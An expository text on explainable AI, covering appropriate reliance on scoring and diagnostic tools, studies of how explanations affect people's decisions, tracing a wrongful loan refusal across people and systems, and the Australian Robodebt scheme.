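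Some of a manager's questions need evidence from outside the model. To find out when the model fails, she has to compare its scores with borrowers' repayment records. If 200 farmers each had a predicted default risk of about 10 per cent and 44 of them defaulted, the model seriously underestimated their risk, and no explanation of their scores would have revealed this.

Drift is a change over time that makes a model less suitable. The applicants may change, for instance if the share with seasonal incomes rises from 12 to 30 per cent. Or the same details may come to mean something different, as with farm incomes that depend on a drying river. Attributions might look the same, because the model would still treat those farm incomes the same way.

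Finally, somebody decided that the model should predict whether payments will be 90 days late rather than, for example, whether a loan will help a farm survive. Every method in this section takes that target as given.

| The manager's question | What can answer it | Example at the loan desk | Can a method applied to the model answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did this applicant get this score? | Feature attribution, a local surrogate or a readable model | Income added 0.15 to the average risk and tenure 0.10 | Yes, though attributions and surrogates only summarise the model |
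| What would change the result? | A counterfactual, checked by running the model again | £6,000 more income with the same time in the job | Yes, but not whether the applicant can make the change |
| How does it treat a whole group? | Matched test cases, or a surrogate checked for that group | Pairs of files that differ only in seasonal income | Yes |
| When does it fail? | Scores compared with later repayments, group by group | 44 defaults among 200 farmers, where the model predicted about 20 | **No**, it also needs outcomes |
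| Has it drifted? | Dated records of applicants, scores, updates and repayments | More defaults at the same score since the river began to dry up | **No**, it needs records over time |
| Who set the target and the cut-off? | Committee minutes, the supplier's documents and the people involved | The risk committee lowered the limit from 10 to 8 per cent | **No** |

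## Do explanations help people judge when to follow the system?

Suppose the loan officer can now see how much an applicant's income and time in his job contributed to his score. She still has to decide whether to follow the score, and an accurate explanation of it may not help her. Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. People can fail at this through automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without properly checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it. They can also fail by dismissing the output out of habit, even when it is right.

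### Three departments at one hospital

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied radiologists whose AI tools did not explain their results. Starting in January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours over ten months observing work at a large American teaching hospital. They followed 40 radiologists, recorded over 1,000 cases and conducted 33 interviews.

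The radiologists worked in three departments, which diagnosed lung cancer, breast cancer and problems with children's bone growth. Each department had a neural-network tool whose results were close to those of radiologists, according to published research. The radiologists formed their own opinion first and then looked at the tool's result. In most of the cases that Lebovitz and colleagues observed, the result differed from the radiologist's opinion. This left radiologists less certain than before, because they had no way to find out why.

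The lung radiologists searched CT scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. A single scan can show hundreds of small white circles that are only normal tissue or bone. The tool marked what it classified as nodules. When it marked something a radiologist had passed over, the radiologist zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring images, changed the contrast and looked at the patient's earlier scans. One radiologist examined three unexpected marks, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Another recognised two marks as protruding bone.

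Lebovitz and colleagues call this checking "AI interrogation practices". It took extra time, but the lung radiologists regularly changed their diagnoses because of it, and they felt surer of their conclusions even when they overruled the tool. When the tool stopped working one afternoon, a radiologist put her case aside, phoned a technician, and then reluctantly finished the diagnosis without the tool.

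The breast radiologists each saw more than 100 patients a day and spent an average of less than three minutes on a case. Their tool marked suspicious places with a star, a triangle or a plus sign, depending on the type of abnormality. They usually glanced at an unexpected mark and dismissed it, often because they had already judged that place harmless. If the tool didn't mark a place that worried them, they remained concerned. Some found it useful for spotting tiny calcium deposits in dense tissue, but most regarded it as one more thing to check.

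Bone age measures how far a child's skeleton has developed and helps doctors decide whether to prescribe growth hormone. Radiologists compared an x-ray of the child's hand with a textbook that had one standard picture for each year of age. They considered this a simple task and were keen to have a tool for it. The tool gave an age in years and months, which roughly matched their own estimate in only about a third of cases. One radiologist estimated a boy's bone age at between eight and nine, while the tool put it close to ten. She looked again at the same x-ray and the same book, found nothing new and kept her estimate. Her colleagues rarely changed theirs either.

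In published tests, the bone-age tool had agreed with radiologists on whether a result was "normal" or "abnormal" in more than 95 per cent of cases. The tool and the radiologists could still often disagree about the age itself, since two estimates a year apart can both fall within the normal range. Hospital staff who had read only the published figure would not have expected their radiologists to disagree with the tool so often.

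The radiologists also wondered which bones the tool relied on, because some radiologists gave little weight to the wrist. Software existed that could highlight the parts of the x-ray that mattered most to the result, but the hospital had not installed it. The highlighting would have answered their question, though it would not have shown whether the estimate was right. A radiologist who gave little weight to the wrist and saw that the tool had relied on it would have had a reason to discount the estimate.

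### Why the lung radiologists looked again

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the difference between departments: whether the tool reduced the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could examine.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images to examine | Several series of thin slices, with adjustable views | Four flat and four three-dimensional images | One x-ray |
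| Time | Strong pressure, but radiologists made time | Under three minutes a case | Strong pressure, with 40 to 50 other diagnoses a day |
| Doubt before seeing the tool's result | High, mainly about finding every nodule | High, mainly about whether an abnormality was cancer | Fairly low |
| Opinion of the tool | It found things they could miss | Seldom worth the time | Promising, then puzzling |
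| Response to disagreement | Examined it and often changed the diagnosis | Usually dismissed it | Looked at the same x-ray again and rarely changed |

The departments differed in all of these respects at once, so the study cannot show which mattered most. Time pressure alone does not explain the difference well, because the lung radiologists were also under strong pressure. But it probably mattered a great deal for the breast radiologists. If the tool disagreed with one of them on 60 of her 100 patients a day, and each disagreement took two minutes to look into, she would need two extra hours.

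The tools may also have helped with different parts of the work. Lung radiologists were most worried about overlooking a nodule, and a mark on the scan showed them where to look. Once they had looked, they could often make the judgment themselves. Breast radiologists found it harder to decide whether an abnormality was cancer. A mark showed them that the tool had classified the place as suspicious, but gave them no new evidence to help them decide.

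Lebovitz and colleagues call the lung radiologists' way of working "engaged augmentation" and regard theirs as the only one of the three departments in which people and AI combined their knowledge. They argue that the other two were closer to automation, which would be true if the radiologists had accepted every result without thinking. But in most of the breast and bone-age cases they describe, radiologists ignored the tool, which is closer to working without it.

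People can examine a system's output carefully and still rely on it too much or too little. Lebovitz and colleagues could not tell which diagnoses were right because they lacked full information about patients' later health. The lung radiologists may sometimes have abandoned a correct opinion for a wrong one, and the breast radiologists may have been right to dismiss most of the marks. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back because of an area the tool had not marked, and a colleague who studied the new images judged the area benign. The tool may have been right not to mark it, but only the patient's later health could confirm that.

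### Would reasons have helped?

A leader of AI research at the hospital thought tools did not need to explain their results as long as users could see how well the tools performed. But two departments made little use of the tools even though all three tools had good published results, which suggests that evidence of good performance isn't always enough to get radiologists to use a tool. Explanations might not have changed this, since a radiologist with three minutes for a patient may not have time to read one.

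The argument for giving doctors a model's reasons is that they can assess those reasons, whereas they can only accept or reject a bare verdict. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, imagine a doctor who prefers one treatment while a model recommends another. She sees that the recommendation rests partly on the patient's ethnicity, looks into it, and learns of a genetic risk she had overlooked. She changes her mind and can use what she learned with future patients. If the model had made a rare mistake about ethnicity, she might have caught it in the same way.

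Lim and colleagues concede that this patient would have done just as well if the doctor had deferred to a model that gave no reasons. They also accept that a hospital can test whether a model is accurate and fair without knowing how it works. But they argue that reasons have additional value, which a hospital must weigh against any loss of accuracy or speed. Reasons have this value only when the explanation closely matches what the model does. This is a philosophical argument about what a doctor could do with a good explanation, and experiments are needed to test whether people actually do it.

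### Counting the right and wrong decisions

To tell whether an explanation helped, a researcher needs to know whether the person's decision and the system's were each correct before the person saw the explanation. Suppose a loan officer and a scoring model separately decide the same 100 applications, and the bank knows the correct decision for each one.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
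| Officer right | 60 | 10 |
| Officer wrong | 20 | 10 |

Working alone, the officer gets 70 applications right and the model gets 80. Each application has only two possible answers, so they agree whenever both are wrong. They agree on 70 applications, including ten that both get wrong, and nothing alerts her to those ten. If she keeps her answer whenever the model agrees with it, the result depends on what she does with the 30 disagreements.

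Let a be the share of the 20 cases in which only the model is right and she follows it. Let b be the share of the ten cases in which only she is right and she follows it anyway. The number of correct decisions is:

60 + 20a + 10(1 − b)

This exceeds the model's 80 only if 2a − b is greater than 1.

| What she does when they disagree | a | b | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 0 | 0 | 70 |
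| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75 |
| Always follows the model | 1 | 1 | 80 |
| Follows it more often when it is right | 0.8 | 0.4 | 82 |
| Follows it only when it is right | 1 | 0 | 90 |

An officer who cannot tell the model's good advice from its bad advice has equal values of a and b and can never do better than the model. Even an officer whom the model never misleads must follow it in more than half of the cases where it alone is right, or the bank would get more correct decisions by letting the model decide everything. Keeping a person in the process therefore improves decisions only if that person is fairly good at telling good advice from bad.

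A real bank would find a and b hard to measure. The officer would have to record her decision before seeing the score, just as the radiologists formed their opinions first. The bank would also need to know whether each applicant would have repaid, which it never learns for those it refused. Finally, it would need many decisions. If b is 0.4, an estimate from ten cases has a margin of error of about 0.3 in either direction. Reducing that to about 0.1 would take 100 such cases, and the bank would need 1,000 decisions to get them.

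### One bedroom and three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people use a model better when they can see how it works. In this influential set of experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with help from a simple model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. The model used either two features of each apartment or eight, and participants saw either the weight of each feature or only the predicted price. A fifth group had no model. After practising on 10 apartments, participants with a model went through 12 more. For each, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

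People who saw the two-feature model's weights were the best at guessing its predictions, so in that sense they understood it. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions followed that model. On ordinary apartments, people with any version of the model did better than people without one, but on average they would have done better still by copying the model's predictions.

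Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000, far too much for such a small home. The weights showed the cause of this error, but people who could see them still gave estimates closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model gave the most accurate estimates.

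A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw a model, so the researchers could calculate the "weight of advice". This is how far someone moves from their first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. If an officer puts an applicant's risk at 10 per cent, sees a score of 30 per cent and settles on 20 per cent, the weight of advice is 0.5. Seeing the simple model's weights made no meaningful difference to this measure.

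People who saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better in the third experiment than in the first two. Committing to an estimate first may have made them notice unusual apartments. But the third experiment also gave them less practice and showed the apartments in a different order, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of estimating first.

The fourth experiment tested a more specific remedy, a message pointing out that an apartment had an unusual layout. Among the participants who saw it, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. This supports the researchers' view that the weights had overloaded people with detail and distracted them from the apartment.

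These participants were not experts, and in the first two experiments they received a flat $2.50 however well they did. A loan officer knows more and has more at stake. But the model was about as readable as a model can be, and people could spot its mistake without mathematics. A bank therefore shouldn't assume that officers will notice a similar mistake in a scorecard just because they can read it. A message saying that an applicant's income arrives in two payments a year, and that the model was trained mostly on data from salaried people, might help them more than a list of every weight.

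### What lenders learned from the explanations

Explanations can also change what people believe about the world. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, studied this with a lending game. Each of 607 members of the public had 10 units of money to keep or lend. Those who lent got 20 units back if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had made their choices in an earlier study, and participants saw ten traits of each borrower, such as patience and competitiveness.

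Participants first made decisions about ten borrowers alone. They then made 20 decisions about new borrowers with an AI system's prediction of whether each would repay. Some also saw how much each trait had contributed to the prediction, calculated with LIME, one of the attribution methods described earlier. Finally, participants decided about the original ten borrowers again with no help, and weren't told that they had seen these borrowers before. Nobody learned during the game whether a borrower had repaid.

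Bauer and colleagues measured how strongly each trait influenced participants' lending decisions. Participants at first relied most on agreeableness, but its influence fell by 45 per cent after the explanations indicated that it hardly mattered to the prediction. The explanations gave more importance to competitiveness and patience, and the influence of competitiveness more than tripled, while that of patience almost doubled. These changes are in addition to the effect of seeing the prediction alone.

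The explanations also reduced the influence of the prediction itself by 27 per cent, although both groups expected the system to be about equally accurate. People adopted some of the system's apparent reasoning but relied less on its answer.

Some of this learning lasted after the help stopped. People who had seen explanations had changed how they judged borrowers, while those who had seen only predictions weighed the traits much as they had at the start. So if a bank switched off its scoring system, its officers might still judge applicants partly by what they had learned from the system's explanations.

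This could be useful if the model has found a real pattern that the officers missed. But attributions don't show what causes people to repay, so someone who sees "time in job" at the top of 200 explanations could easily come to believe, wrongly, that people who change jobs are unreliable.

A second study examined such learning among experts by having 153 property professionals estimate the asking prices of real German apartments. Bauer and colleagues conclude that it is subject to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits existing beliefs and discount evidence that does not. An officer who already distrusts farmers might remember every explanation in which seasonal income counted against an applicant and forget those in which it counted in his favour. The explanations would then strengthen a mistaken belief even if they described the model perfectly.

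The studies also found that people applied what they had learned to related decisions. *(Tho)roughly Explained*, a summary of the project from the German financial research institute SAFE, warns that in an extreme case this could encourage discrimination, but the lending game did not measure discrimination at a bank.

### A review of 107 studies

Reinhard and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 107 experimental studies of how people respond to explanations. They searched 20 leading journals and conferences for work published between 2000 and May 2025, then followed the references in the papers they found. Most of the studies date from 2018 or later.

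The results are mixed on almost every outcome. Many studies found that explanations increased trust, but some found no effect and others found less trust, especially when the system was not very accurate. Most of the experiments that measured acceptance of the system's advice found that explanations increased it. A small share measured how well people did the task. Some of those found an improvement, while others found none or a decline, which researchers attributed to information overload and confirmation bias, among other causes. Few studies tested whether people could recognise wrong advice.

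Much of this research therefore cannot show whether explanations improve reliance. Greater acceptance could mean an increase in a, in b or in both. The invented results below, for the same 100 applications as before, show how misleading acceptance can be.

| What the officer sees | a | b | Disagreements in which she follows the model | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.6 | 0.5 | 17 of 30 | 77 |
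| Score and attributions | 0.8 | 0.8 | 24 of 30 | 78 |
| Score and a warning about unusual files | 0.6 | 0.1 | 13 of 30 | 81 |

The warning adds four correct decisions, while the attributions add one. But the attributions greatly increase how often officers accept the system's advice, and the warning reduces it. So a supplier that measured only acceptance would recommend the attributions, even though the warning improves decisions more.

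The type of explanation seems to matter too. Among the studies that Reinhard and colleagues review, Lee and Chew (2023) distinguished agreement with right advice from agreement with wrong advice. They found that counterfactual explanations helped people identify wrong advice and reduced over-reliance among both experts and non-experts, though non-experts still tended to rely on the system too much. In other studies, a statement of how certain the system was helped people adjust their trust, even though it did not describe the system's reasoning.

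Two of the newer studies found benefits. Weller and colleagues (2025) linked explanations of why a system made its prediction to more cases where people overruled it and got a better result. Brito Duarte and colleagues (2025) compared individuals with groups and found that people tended to rely too heavily on AI when they had no explanation. These results are evidence against the claim that explanations only make people more compliant. They do not refute the earlier negative results, which came from different tasks and kinds of explanation.

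Most of the 107 studies took place online, and many used mock-ups so that the researchers could control how often the system was right. That control makes it easier to tell what caused a difference, but the studies leave out much of what shaped behaviour at the hospital, such as queues of patients and years of experience with one tool. A participant who sees 20 cases in an hour has little chance to learn where a system fails and, unlike a manager, doesn't have to answer for the result a year later.

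The reviewers also expect that language models will need new kinds of explanation and new experiments. These models can write persuasive text containing false statements that users may find hard to identify.

### Persuasion or help?

Explanations seem to change what people pay attention to, rather than mainly persuading them to follow the system. The increases in acceptance do suggest persuasion, as do the people who stayed close to an absurd price after seeing how the model had calculated it. But the same people did not follow the readable model more closely on ordinary apartments, and explanations made the lenders in Bauer and colleagues' study rely less on the system's predictions. Whether the change in attention helps depends on what people already know and what they can check.

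Persuasion alone can improve results. If an explanation raises both a and b by 0.2, the officer gains four correct decisions where only the model was right and loses two where only she was right. She is no better at spotting mistakes, but she makes two more correct decisions overall because the model is right alone twice as often as she is.

The effect reverses for any group of applicants that the officer judges more accurately than the model does. Suppose that among 100 farmers, only the model is right about 10 and only the officer is right about 25. The same persuasive explanation would now lead her to correct two wrong decisions but abandon five right ones. If farmers are a small part of the desk's work, the bank's overall accuracy could improve while its decisions about farmers get worse.

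An explanation has the best chance of helping when the officer has relevant knowledge that the model lacks. For example, she may know that a low income in the last three months does not matter for a farmer who is paid in the autumn. If the explanation shows that those three months drove the score, she has a specific reason to overrule the score. An officer who knows nothing about farming could find the same explanation convincing.

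She also needs to be able to check the explanation faster than she could redo the whole assessment. The marks on the lung scans came without reasons, but they were still useful because a radiologist could check them quickly by looking at the marked places. A credit memo that gives the bank statement page beside each figure would let her check what the memo includes just as easily, though it wouldn't help her find what the memo leaves out.

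Finally, she needs the authority to act on what she finds. The German loan consultants described earlier received a page of reasons for every refusal, but they could not overrule the tool. Better explanations might have helped them talk to customers, but could not have helped them decide when to follow the tool, because they had no choice.

Time may matter as much as the design of the explanation. Lebovitz and colleagues note that radiologists ask a colleague for a second opinion only when they are particularly unsure, whereas the AI tools gave one on every case. An officer who spends two minutes reading explanations on each of 40 files a day uses 80 minutes, mostly on files where she and the model agree. If she recorded her own decision first and opened the explanation only when the model's score pointed to a different one, she would read about 12 explanations and could spend more than six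 minutes on each in the same total time. She would still miss the files where both she and the model were wrong, so someone would also have to check a sample of the files where they agreed.

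## What must be explained when people and system produce the result together?

A loan decision depends on more than the model's score. The clerk's data entry, the bank's cut-off, the layout of the loan officer's screen and the time she has for each file can also determine whether an applicant gets a loan. An explanation of the score covers only why the model gave the applicant that number. A manager who has to answer for a wrongful refusal needs an explanation of how the score and these other factors together led to it.

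### Tracing one refusal

Suppose a farmer earns £36,000 a year, nearly all of it after the autumn harvest, and applies for a loan in July. He qualifies under the bank's lending policy, which counts a farmer's income over a full year, but the bank refuses him. Because the refusal breaks the bank's policy, the manager can call it a mistake without knowing whether the farmer would have repaid.

The entry screen has a field for average monthly income over the last three months. An experienced clerk would have entered the farmer's average over the whole year, £3,000, but a new clerk follows the label and types £400. The model predicts a default risk of 9 per cent, above the risk committee's limit of 8 per cent. The system refers the file to the officer with the "Refuse" button preselected, and she would have to write a justification to approve it. She has 40 files to finish that day and accepts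 the selection after 90 seconds. The farmer can appeal within 14 days by sending three recent payslips, but he is self-employed and has none.

A feature attribution would correctly identify low income as the main contributor to the score. The farmer, who earns £36,000 a year, would be baffled by that reason. The manager needs records from every stage to find out what went wrong.

| Stage | What happened | Record needed | Who holds it |
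|---|---|---|---|
| Data field | The clerk entered £400 instead of £3,000 | The bank statements, the figure she typed and the field's label on that date | The branch has the statements, and the IT department has the rest |
| Model | It predicted a 9 per cent risk | The model version, its inputs and output, and a description of the training loans | The bank logs the score, and the supplier knows the training data |
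| Cut-off | The risk committee had lowered the limit from 10 to 8 per cent | Minutes that give the committee's reasons | The committee's secretary |
| Screen | The officer accepted the preselected refusal | A picture of the screen on that date and a log of the documents she opened | The IT department or the supplier |
| Target | She had 40 files to finish | The target and the length of her queue that day | The branch manager |
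| Appeal | The farmer could not supply payslips | The refusal letter, the appeal rules and notes of his calls | The complaints department |

The supplier may decline to describe its training data, and the IT department may not keep a screenshot of the old screen after an update. The bank has to start keeping these records before it knows which refusals it will need to explain.

### Several right answers

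A common test for a cause is whether the result would have happened without it. A manager can apply this test by changing one thing at a time and keeping everything else the same.

| Change | What would have happened |
|---|---|
| The clerk enters £3,000 | The model predicts 6 per cent, and the system recommends approval |
| The committee keeps the limit at 10 per cent | The predicted 9 per cent falls within the limit |
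| The supplier trains the model on more farm loans | The model predicts 7 per cent even with the £400 figure, because farmers with little summer income usually repay |
| The screen has no preselected answer | The officer still refuses, because she has no time to open the bank statements |
| The officer has half as many files | She still refuses, because she rarely questions a preselected answer |
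| The screen has no preselected answer and she has half as many files | She opens the statements, sees last autumn's harvest payment and approves |
| The bank accepts annual accounts in an appeal | It refuses him at first and reverses the decision later |

Any one of the first three changes would have prevented the refusal. The clerk's figure and the committee's limit were each a cause, because the refusal depended on both. People may agree on every fact and still argue over which was the real cause.

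The screen and the target are harder to judge because either alone was enough to stop the officer from looking further. Removing only one would have changed nothing, so a manager who tested single changes would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. She also has to test removing both.

The manager can easily run the model again with £3,000 and compare the result with both limits. She can't recreate the officer's afternoon, but she could give 20 officers similar practice files, vary the preselected answer and the time allowed, and count how many open the statements.

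Knowing the causes is not enough to decide which one to fix. Returning the limit to 10 per cent would also approve many applicants whom the committee meant to refuse, while relabelling the income field would mainly affect people with irregular incomes. It is also not enough to decide who is to blame, since the clerk followed the label exactly.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did harm on a very large scale without using machine learning. From 2015, the government used it to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated the scheme, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of its findings.

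By law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight. The tax office had only the totals that employers reported, often for a whole year. If a total did not match what the person had declared, and the person did not explain the difference, the system divided the total evenly among the fortnights and recalculated the benefit.

Suppose a woman earned $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income. Her employer reported $13,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is $500 each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100, the calculation produces an overpayment of $200 in each of those 13 fortnights, or $2,600 in all, although she owes nothing. The benefit rule and figures are invented, but the real method worked the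 same way and was simple enough to follow with a calculator.

Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services had compared its records with tax data for years. It had sometimes used averaging too, often with the recipient's agreement, but it treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year, compliance officers read about 20,000 of the files most likely to involve overpayments, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, required employers to give details. Under Robodebt, the department acted on the employer's figure unless the recipient disproved it. It asked about earnings from as long as five years before, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. It also left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters so that people would respond online.

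Removing the officers' checks allowed the scheme to grow. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic decision-making and system destructiveness*, cite an official estimate of 783,000 interventions in 2016–17, about 39 times the old annual number. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online version. Newspapers reported families receiving debt notices at Christmas and a young man's suicide. In 2020 the government announced that it would repay or cancel the debts based on averaging, which meant refunding $746 million to about 381,000 people and writing off $1.751 billion.

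The method was easy to explain, but the department did not explain it. Its debt notices gave no reasons, and people who confirmed their annual earnings online got no warning that the system would average those earnings. A clear explanation would have helped some of these people object in time, but not those whose letters went to an old address, or those who knew the debt was wrong but had worked for a firm that no longer existed. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact.

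As with the farmer, more than one change would have prevented many of the false debts. Averaging was the wrong method for people with irregular earnings, and using their actual fortnightly income would have worked. A compliance officer who checked with the employer would often have caught the error too. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission, which called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did".

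Appeals did little to correct the scheme. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal cancelled individual debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department followed the tribunal's directions in those cases but kept using averaging for everyone else. Since the tribunal did not publish these decisions, other people were unlikely to learn about them.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues analysed 114 public documents and concluded that the damage came from a combination of limits in the technology, the managers' thinking, the staff's roles and the law, each of which made others worse. For example, staff who could see a mistake often had no permission to correct it, so distressed people kept calling and the staff had even less time. The researchers explain why the scheme continued partly by escalation of commitment, the tendency to persist with a failing course of action. The money coming in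 made complaints easier for managers to dismiss.

The commission obtained more than 958,000 documents and found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. Public documents had been enough to show how the parts of the scheme affected each other, but they did not show how much people had concealed.

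The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language, let independent experts examine their rules and algorithms, and give people a clear way to seek review. It also wanted officials to record the assumptions and data behind these programmes, and their reasons for leaving any legal advice in draft. Most of these records concern the decisions around the calculation, as do the minutes and appeal rules at the loan desk.

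### Explaining the work around the model

Some researchers on explainable AI want explanations to cover more of this surrounding work. In *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Saha and colleagues (2023) start from Ackerman's idea of a gap between what people need socially and what technology can support. They doubt that anyone can close this gap for good, because people's needs keep changing and software is rigid, so they propose mapping it instead. They developed a method for this from projects in sales and mental health, then applied it to cybersecurity.

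In the sales project, a large technology company had spent $5 million on a system that recommended prices for deals typically worth between $500,000 and $2 million. A seller who quoted too high a price could lose the client as well as the deal. Before following a recommendation, she might want to know what happened when a colleague followed a similar one. Ehsan had earlier proposed "social transparency", or showing people who did what with a system, when and why.

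At the loan desk, the officer could have learned from a note on the farmer's file that a colleague overruled two farmers' scores last month because the income field covers only three months. That might have prevented the refusal without changing the model. Such notes could also spread mistakes, since an officer in a hurry may copy a colleague's poor decision as readily as a good one.

Employees can also work out an explanation together. *Accounts, Accountability and Agency for Safe and Ethical AI* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2020) describes how British breast-screening staff use a shared form. The radiographer who takes the images might note that a woman has pain her doctor thinks is muscular. The first radiologist adds a comment about what the images show, and the second can use that comment. Together, the form and the images let each person make sense of what the others did.

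An early prototype of a computer-aided tool marked suspicious areas on images but gave no reasons, so radiologists supplied their own from experience. One dismissed a mark at the edge of the film as an artefact because the tool often marked that area. Procter and colleagues call this "repairing" what the machine shows, and warn that such explanations can be useful but unreliable. A radiologist who has learned to ignore marks near the edge could miss a real abnormality there.

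Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, wants employers to organise such joint interpretation deliberately. His example is predictive maintenance, in which companies use data to anticipate machine faults. Specialists can interpret the AI system's output together, adapt their workflows and refine the system's rules, which he calls keeping the organisation in the loop. He accepts that this takes effort and expects it to help most in companies that seek continuous improvement.

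A bank could have the clerk, the officer and someone with access to the supplier discuss ten disputed files each month. The clerk knows which figure the label specifies and the officer knows when farmers are paid, so the group would have a good chance of finding the fault in the income field even if neither the clerk nor the officer understood the model.

In *eXplainability Design Canvas (XDC)*, El Oualidi and Assar (2026) offer a visual tool for planning explanations across an organisation. Groups with different expertise use the canvas to set out what each needs explained. El Oualidi and Assar treat explainability as something an organisation designs, and they argue that organisations create opacity of their own. The farmer's refusal fits that argument, because almost every record in the trace was readable by someone, but no department had them all. But a completed canvas would not prove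 that the bank can explain a refusal, just as a tidy file did not prove that Suchman's office staff had followed the procedure.

### Communication and entanglement

Two other proposals question what an explanation is. Keenan and Sokol (2023), in *Mind the Gap!*, apply the work of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that society consists entirely of communication. In his theory, information can't pass directly between social systems such as law, science and the economy, and each interprets events in its own terms. On this view, software does not communicate, although its output can prompt people to do so.

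This is an unusual way to define communication, but it helps to show why a single explanation is unlikely to serve everyone. Suppose the bank reports that the farmer's risk was 9 per cent and the bank's limit was 8. The risk committee reads this as an expected loss, a lawyer asks whether it is a lawful reason to refuse, and the farmer wants to know what is wrong with his farm. Keenan and Sokol therefore favour explanations that people can question and that adapt to what they ask.

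Keenan and Sokol also argue that communication can succeed without perfect understanding. The person only needs enough confidence to accept or reject the new information in the situation at hand. That standard looks too weak by itself, because the German loan consultants who invented reasons for refusals often satisfied their customers, so their explanations might have met it. Keenan and Sokol also want automated predictions to be reliable over time, but a bank would still need a separate check that the reasons it gives are true.

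In *Emergent, not Immanent*, Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026) draw on Karen Barad, whose work also underlies the entanglement view of technology. They reject three assumptions they find in much research on explainable AI: that what needs explaining is inside the model, that people can discover it there, and that the explainer and the tools hardly affect it. They argue that explanations emerge when people use particular tools on a model in a particular setting. On this view, designers should let users compare several explanations, including conflicting ones.

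They are right that the choice of tool matters. Two Shapley methods can divide the same score differently, so the division depends partly on the method. But some facts about the model do not depend on who is asking. If the same version returns 9 per cent for £400 and 6 per cent for £3,000 every time anyone runs it, the manager has learned a fact about the model that was true before she looked. What the difference means for the farmer depends on the bank's policy and the people who apply it.

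### Can anyone test a wider explanation?

If an explanation has to cover everything that contributed to an outcome, a critic can always find something missing. Nobody could then show that a system is explainable, and a supplier could blame any bad result on the customer's organisation. Keenan and Sokol note that researchers have no universally agreed way to evaluate even explanations in the narrower, technical sense. Requiring explanations to cover targets, screens and appeals as well would seem to make evaluation harder.

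The best reply is to keep the two accounts separate and test each against a question chosen in advance. Explainability can keep its narrower meaning and refer only to the reasons for a system's output. The test for the account of the outcome is whether someone can use it to find out what would have changed the decision. For example, a claim that the clerk's figure caused the refusal is wrong if the model still returns 9 per cent when the manager enters £3,000.

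A bank could also test whether the additional records are worth keeping. It could write 60 practice refusals, each with a known fault, ten for each of the six stages. One group of investigators would get only an explanation of the score, and another would also get the records. If the first group found an average of 15 faults and the second found 45, the records would clearly help. If both found about 15, the records would not be worth keeping. Some of the practice refusals should have two faults, because investigators may stop looking once they have found one.

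This exercise would not test the Barad-inspired account itself, since the faults exist before anyone investigates them. The account's supporters could rightly reply that the bank decided what to count as a fault when it designed the exercise. Even so, the bank would learn which investigators found more of the faults it cared about.

Keeping records of the work could also change how people do it. Procter and colleagues point out that organisations may use recorded accounts to hold staff responsible for past actions. An officer who knows that the bank logs which documents she opens might open every bank statement for a second and read none of them. The bank could then not tell from the log whether she had checked the farmer's income.

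Finally, the bank has to decide how far back to trace the causes. The committee may have lowered its limit because defaults rose after the closure of a local mill, which may have closed because of foreign competition. A reasonable place to stop is the earliest decision that the bank or its supplier could have made differently. The account would then include the committee's limit and the label on the income field, but not the mill's closure.

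## How can managers oversee a system they cannot fully explain?

The manager of the loan desk has to answer for refusals by a scoring model whose rule nobody at the bank can state in a few sentences. Researchers disagree about what she should do with it. Some think the bank should replace it with a model that people can understand. Others would keep it if it has passed thorough tests, even if nobody can explain it. The bank could also keep it but restrict what it can do, so that its mistakes do less harm and are easier to notice.

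### Readable models or proven ones

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models. She argued that organisations should stop using black-box models for high-stakes decisions, because a separate explanation of such a model can never match it completely. She also argued that readable models are not usually less accurate when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised features, as loan applications do. *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) repeats her main reason for this second claim in its advice to managers. When data are limited and outcomes uncertain, many different models usually predict about equally well, and there is a good chance that at least one model in this group, known as the Rashomon set, is readable.

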